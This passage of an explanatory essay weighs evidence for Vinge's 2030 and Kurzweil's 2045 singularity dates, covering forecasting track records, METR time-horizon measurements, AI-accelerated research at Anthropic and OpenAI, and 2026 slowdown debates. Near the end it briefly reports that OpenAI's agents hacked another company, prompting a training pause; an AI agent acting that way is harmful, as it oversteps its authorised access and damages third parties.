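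Each forecast received a Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows averages over all three time spans.

| Forecaster | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
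| Other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Someone who always gave the true overall frequency | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

The last row is hard to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Both groups beat it on both subjects, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Events that nuclear experts considered more than 50 percent likely failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the other participants. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

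A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For nuclear forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, a larger gap than at shorter spans. These scores are so high that the questions were probably fairly easy, though the participants may also have been unusually good.

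The experts most likely succeeded because a country needs years to build a bomb, and its reactors, enrichment plants and past tests provide clues. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, long before the first round of questions. A specialist in 1993 had no comparable clues to how far away superhuman intelligence was, because nobody knew what building it would take.

The data are also thin, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The evidence that experts could spot real changes comes from the only three new nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

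Tetlock and colleagues also show how much a forecaster's rank can depend on one rare event. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, because they had given it a lower probability.

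On the same question, knowing that the experts had been more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help a reader with more distant dates, because the two groups' estimates were nearly the same. They put the chance of nuclear war at 29 and 30 percent over the next 50 years, and at 40 and 42 percent over the next 100 years, to 2097.

Long forecasts also require people to work out how a risk builds up over time. If an event has a probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

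P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10 percent chance in each five-year period compounds to 41 percent over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates for later dates by less than this compounding requires. So someone can judge the next five years well and still give a poor estimate for the next forty.

### What can past futurists show?

Muehlhauser looked for more evidence on long-range forecasts. He examined several existing studies and commissioned another, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

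Vague wording was one obstacle to checking forecasts. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, this came true in a different decade than if it means millions or billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 percent too high.

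Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, which makes them hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 percent sure of each prediction, but badly if they claimed to be 90 percent sure. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't say how confident he was. If it came in 2031, his mistake would be serious if he had been 99 percent confident and minor if he had been 70 percent confident.

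Many studies also lacked a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the predictions had been hard to make. Muehlhauser did not conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible. Open Philanthropy reports that accuracy in Tetlock's published results declined less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the common claim that expert forecasts decline towards chance after five years.

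Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because they were famous for their stories, he was not selecting people for having made correct predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead.

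| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate if ambiguous ones count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 percent | 40 percent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 percent | 28 percent |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", meaning mediocre but far from hopeless. He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong among the predictions that Arb considered difficult.

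Most of the predictions had no clear date, which is a serious gap in evidence about timing. Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions, so the results mainly measure how often these writers foresaw the right development, not how well they judged when it would happen. Only 18 of the scored predictions were difficult, purely technological and clearly dated, and 11 of them were correct.

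A reader of Karnofsky's post also objected to some of the scoring. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, though the first person orbited the Earth in 1961.

Dan Luu, the software engineer who scored Kurzweil at 7 percent, reached the opposite conclusion about futurists in the same year. He took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that none had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10 percent, while several others made predictions too vague to score. Strict marking explains only part of the difference from Karnofsky's results, because the three novelists still score between 28 and 40 percent if every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong. The choice of people and predictions must also matter.

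To see what separated good forecasters from bad ones, Luu compared the futurists with people he remembered as more accurate. The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they seldom studied their mistakes. The more accurate group included the programmer Steve Yegge, who knew his industry in detail and judged his own errors harshly. Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison, but the nuclear experts' success also suggests that detailed knowledge helps.

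The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score in Luu's review, having won all 23 of his bets. He mostly waits for other people to make extreme claims and then bets against them. This is a sound way to win bets, and someone who always bet against a singularity would win every time until one happened. But as Luu points out, this method will never forecast a big change until that change is already very likely.

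### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined economists' forecasts in Wall Street Journal surveys. Economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall than those who had not.

This happens because reckless forecasters predict extreme outcomes more often. Suppose an economic boom comes once in ten years. Of 100 economists, 80 are careful and each predicts a boom in one year out of twenty. The other 20 are reckless and each predicts one every other year. When the boom comes, about 4 careful economists and 10 reckless ones will have predicted it. More than two-thirds of those who got it right are reckless, though only a fifth of the group is. Over the ten years, each reckless economist is wrong about five times and each careful one about 1.4 times.

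In the earlier example of 1,000 people guessing a year for the singularity, a correct guess was weak evidence of skill, but here a correct call is evidence of poor judgement because these economists vary in how readily they predict something extreme. The singularity would be about as extreme as an outcome can be, so the people who named the right year might include many who also predicted other upheavals that never came.

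The effect disappears if the successful forecasters had better information and not just more willingness to predict extremes. Distinguishing the two requires seeing their failed predictions too, or the reasoning behind the correct one. Kurzweil was right to be confident early on about cheap computing, but he was also confident about nanotechnology and life expectancy, where progress has been much slower than he predicted.

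### Did the more accurate forecasters expect a different future?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let researchers compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their long-term views. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

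In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so accuracy gave almost no guidance about whose forecasts for the century to prefer.

Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions. The participants differed little in accuracy, with superforecasters and specialists scoring almost the same, so any link would have been hard to detect. Nobody yet knows which of the views about 2100 are correct, either. But a reader could not settle the disagreement by siding with the better forecasters, because they disagreed among themselves.

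The participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
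| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

On all four questions, the specialists gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the specialists. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved. If all four answers came from a single judgement about that speed, the evidence is closer to a single likelihood ratio of between two and four.

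The participants were too optimistic, however, about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. The specialists were again more optimistic, but this time they were further off. A reader therefore can't correct a date for the singularity by assuming that forecasters are always too cautious or that specialists are always more accurate.

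Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, did better than most individuals. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but even that did not beat the trend. This does not necessarily support Vinge and Kurzweil, who both extended trends, because the resolved questions covered less than three years, and many concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Extending the growth of world population also worked well over short periods, long after the acceleration behind von Foerster's date had ended.

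More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the specialists if it happens, but only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1, in favour of the superforecasters if it doesn't. The question can therefore discredit the superforecasters much more than the specialists.

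### Do dates for human-level AI follow a pattern?

If forecasters have no good way to date human-level AI, other influences may shape the dates they choose. Armstrong and Sotala looked for two such influences in their collection of 95 predictions.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. When a forecaster gave a range, he took the middle, so Vinge's 2005 to 2030 would become 2017. When a forecaster predicted only a superhuman machine or a partial success, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. This method makes the dates easy to plot, but it hides how uncertain each forecaster was and mixes different events.

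One suspicion was that people place AI about twenty years away whatever the current date. A date that close makes a forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong for most of the forecaster's career. Predictions cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead, which fits this suspicion. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39 percent) fell in that range.

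The split between experts and non-experts rested on the spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) notes that exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the supposed number of experts, which suggests that the label was used to identify the experts. An AI researcher who explained a date with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Grace judged that about ten entries were clearly in the wrong group and that about thirty were doubtful for other reasons.

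On the corrected reading, predictions based on authority resembled those based on other methods. Grace suggested this was probably because people mention their reasons somewhat at random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

In Armstrong's regrouping by occupation, only 8 percent of predictions by researchers working on human-level AI put it more than 75 years away, compared with 23 percent for other AI researchers and 50 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. People who expect human-level AI soon are probably more likely to choose it as their field, so this difference may not come from better knowledge.

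The error does not affect the finding that dates about twenty years away were the most common overall. That finding is a reason to suspect a new prediction of "twenty years from now", but not equally for every forecaster. Kurzweil may still be wrong, but he has kept his date of 2029 since 1999, even as the wait has shrunk from thirty years to three.

The other suspicion was that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, whose ideas had influenced him.

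Whether Kurzweil's forecasts fall within his own expected lifetime depends on which date a critic picks. He was born in 1948 and hopes that technology will greatly extend human life. An American man of 57, his age in 2005, could expect to live to about 80, or until about 2028, which almost exactly matches his date for human-level AI. He would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so that date fits only if the critic also accepts his optimism about medicine.

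Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22 percent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17 percent would have fallen in that window. The data therefore give no real support to the law, although Kurzweil's 2029 fits it.

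## What evidence could decide between 2030 and 2045?

Vinge and Kurzweil expect superhuman intelligence at about the same time, so rapid AI progress before 2030 would support both forecasts. Deciding between 2030 and 2045 requires evidence about how quickly superhuman machines would change everything else. By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research, but it had not visibly sped up the world economy.

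### Putting both dates on one event

Vinge's test for the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Kurzweil expects around 2030. Kurzweil uses "singularity" only for the later point when people merge with AI, and we can infer little about the timing of that from Vinge's interval.

| Event | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence exists | 2005 to 2030 | About 2029 to the early 2030s |
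| Progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Within months of the first event in a hard takeoff, possibly decades later in a soft one | 2045 |

For the first event, the forecasts differ by a few years at most, so most of the apparent fifteen-year gap between 2030 and 2045 comes from differing definitions. For the second, the real disagreement could range from zero to fifteen years, depending on the kind of takeoff.

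In 1993 Vinge leaned towards a fast transition. He expected the "Posthuman era" to begin within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or even a day or two. People can imagine and reject a plan thousands of times faster than natural selection can test one on living animals, and he thought superhuman minds would bring a similar jump in speed. Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

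If a superhuman machine appeared in 2029 and transformed the world within a year or two, Kurzweil's 2045 would be much too late. If the transformation took until the 2040s, Vinge would have been right about the machine and Kurzweil about the transformation. The machine's arrival alone would therefore not decide between the two dates.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long people need for each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. If horizons keep doubling every few months, AI will soon handle projects that take people months, which would favour superhuman AI by 2030, whereas a long stall would favour a later date.

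So far there has been no stall. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised a forecast she had made seven weeks earlier, in January, that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR had since estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months before.

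These figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is this wide because METR had few long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for many of them. The top is about twelve times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add much more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier rapid growth in time horizons came from this easier range, so that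 growth is a poor guide to how fast longer horizons will grow.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for Vinge's date because a machine that cannot tell a good research idea from a bad one still needs people to direct it.

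AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeed less often in everyday work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete assignments from its researchers. For assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For those of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. So even in October the agents failed at more than half of these assignments, although METR had put a model's horizon at 12 hours early in the year. The figures are OpenAI's own, and its researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved.

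The technology writer Naam makes the same comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. He calculates that agents can reliably handle tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

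A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months of progress if each doubling takes four months. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay superhuman AI by less than two years. Part of the gap may come from how METR measures human time, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer METR has in mind. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Five months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, forecasts based on METR's curve will be too early by a larger margin each year.

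### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Vinge's runaway requires machines to speed up further progress. If progress continues at a steady rate after AI begins contributing to research, a long interval like Kurzweil's becomes more plausible.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, could show whether progress is accelerating. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. Both rates are rapid, but the difference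 between them is too small to show runaway acceleration.

Anthropic's internal data show a much larger change. METR's researchers examined the data for eleven weeks and published their conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

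Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It gave reasons for caution, since the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

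Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The figures also depend on models that the company had not released. In Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*| 

the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

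In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if the figure is accurate, research could be only twice as fast. Suppose AI does 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Research that took 100 days would then take 45 days plus about 5, or half the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 45 days would remain and research would be only 2.2 times as fast, so a runaway depends on AI taking over the work that people still do.

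OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The effect on overall progress should be smaller, because research also depends on computing power.

The same staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Agents' success rates varied by job, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures for increased research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

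AI is thus helping to build its successors, as Vinge expected, but people still direct the work. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

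### Output and employment

AI research could speed up while the rest of the world still changes slowly, and this possibility matters most for the 2045 date. Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached. Rapid economic growth would be another sign. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years.

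By late 2026, world output was still growing at roughly its usual rate, and no large economy had the mass unemployment that Vinge described. This is evidence that today's AI spreads through the economy slowly, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman AI, which could do work that current systems can't. The most useful evidence would come if AI research became fully automated while factories, hospitals and building sites changed little. That would favour a long interval between Vinge's event and Kurzweil's.

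### Current forecasts and why they differ

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than work without AI. In November 2026 they judged that this would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially slowed development on purpose. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task, which would meet Vinge's test.

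Most of their simpler methods extend a recent trend. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives the third quarter of 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that researchers report from using AI gives mid-2028. A more detailed model, in which automation speeds up later progress, gives February 2027.

These dates have moved a great deal within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, later revised to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought an automated coder needed a time horizon of one year instead of three. At four months per doubling, that change alone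 brings the date forward by about six months. By November, the group thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The group had already recognised this weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The November forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with AI responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasting group converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is close to 2^0.8. In August, the group's most aggressive model had given this speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. If the true overall figure is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, instead of 2, the same calculation gives about 1.2 (1.3^0.8), and the case for 2027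 would be much weaker. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it warned that its modelling might contain errors.

Other forecasts are older and ask about different events.

| Source | When people made the forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
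| Metaculus | October 2025 | AI passes a long Turing test with well-informed judges | Median of May 2029 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 1 percent by 2030 |
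| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | 2022 | The same event | 9 percent by 2030 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The wording of the question therefore changed the answer by far more than the fifteen years between 2030 and 2045. Respondents may picture separate intellectual problems when they read "task", and a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation".

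Some of the remaining difference comes from which work each forecast covers. Automating AI research requires no robots, whereas automating every occupation does. Some also comes from timing, since the respondents in 2022 and 2023 had not seen the agents of 2026. Forecasters who expect automated research to accelerate further research put later milestones close together, while those who expect bottlenecks spread them over decades. None of these forecasts gives a date for people merging with AI, so they bear on Vinge's interval much more directly than on Kurzweil's 2045.

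### Claims that the singularity has begun

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He had already written in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the takeoff had started, and described a gradual process in which each astonishing advance soon becomes routine. This resembles Vinge's soft takeoff, in which people argue about when it began. A week after Altman's claim, two South African experts agreed on how to test whether the singularity had begun, but disagreed on whether AI had passed the test (van Rooyen, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, 2026).

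Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, made a similar claim on 22 November, when he welcomed people to the singularity and said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He did not name a model or offer specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days before Musk's statement, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

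The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His objection is decisive if "greater than human" means better at everything people do, but matters less if the phrase means better at the most difficult intellectual work. Vinge never specified which he meant.

The proof would be a remarkable achievement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. A few days later, Zvi's *AI #196* treated it as settled and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A mathematician and a machine produced the proof together, which fits Vinge's route of intelligence amplification. But even if the proof is correct, one result in one field does not show that the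 pair surpasses people in general.

By Kurzweil's test, the singularity has clearly not begun, because nobody has expanded their mind a millionfold by connecting it to the cloud.

### What if people slow AI down?

Vinge, Kurzweil and McKenna did not allow for a deliberate slowdown in their dates. Vinge considered one but argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government fears it. In his view, the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

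The events of 2026 partly support him. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI backed the idea, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. METR, which was examining Anthropic at the time, found that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could help other developers go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Competition evidently still affected what Anthropic was willing to publish, even though it favoured slowing down.

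On the other hand, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents hacked another company, which shows that a leading developer can pause without a law or treaty requiring it. The pause probably had little effect on the dates. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on Epoch's index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Researchers can also keep developing ideas and chipmakers can keep building hardware during a pause, so a company can make up some of the lost time afterwards.

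A much longer slowdown could change the outcome. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is one year away at the current pace. To delay it by three years, until the end of 2030, developers would have to work at a quarter of that pace for four years. They would also need a way to verify compliance. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Amodei has proposed legislation, and some members of Congress want a pause.

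Vinge's argument is about whether people can prevent the singularity permanently, but his forecast ends in 2030, so a delay of a few years could make it wrong. Bans could cause such a delay even if competition eventually made all of them fail. A missed date would then be weak evidence against his reasoning about technology, since people might have postponed the singularity because they believed the forecasts.
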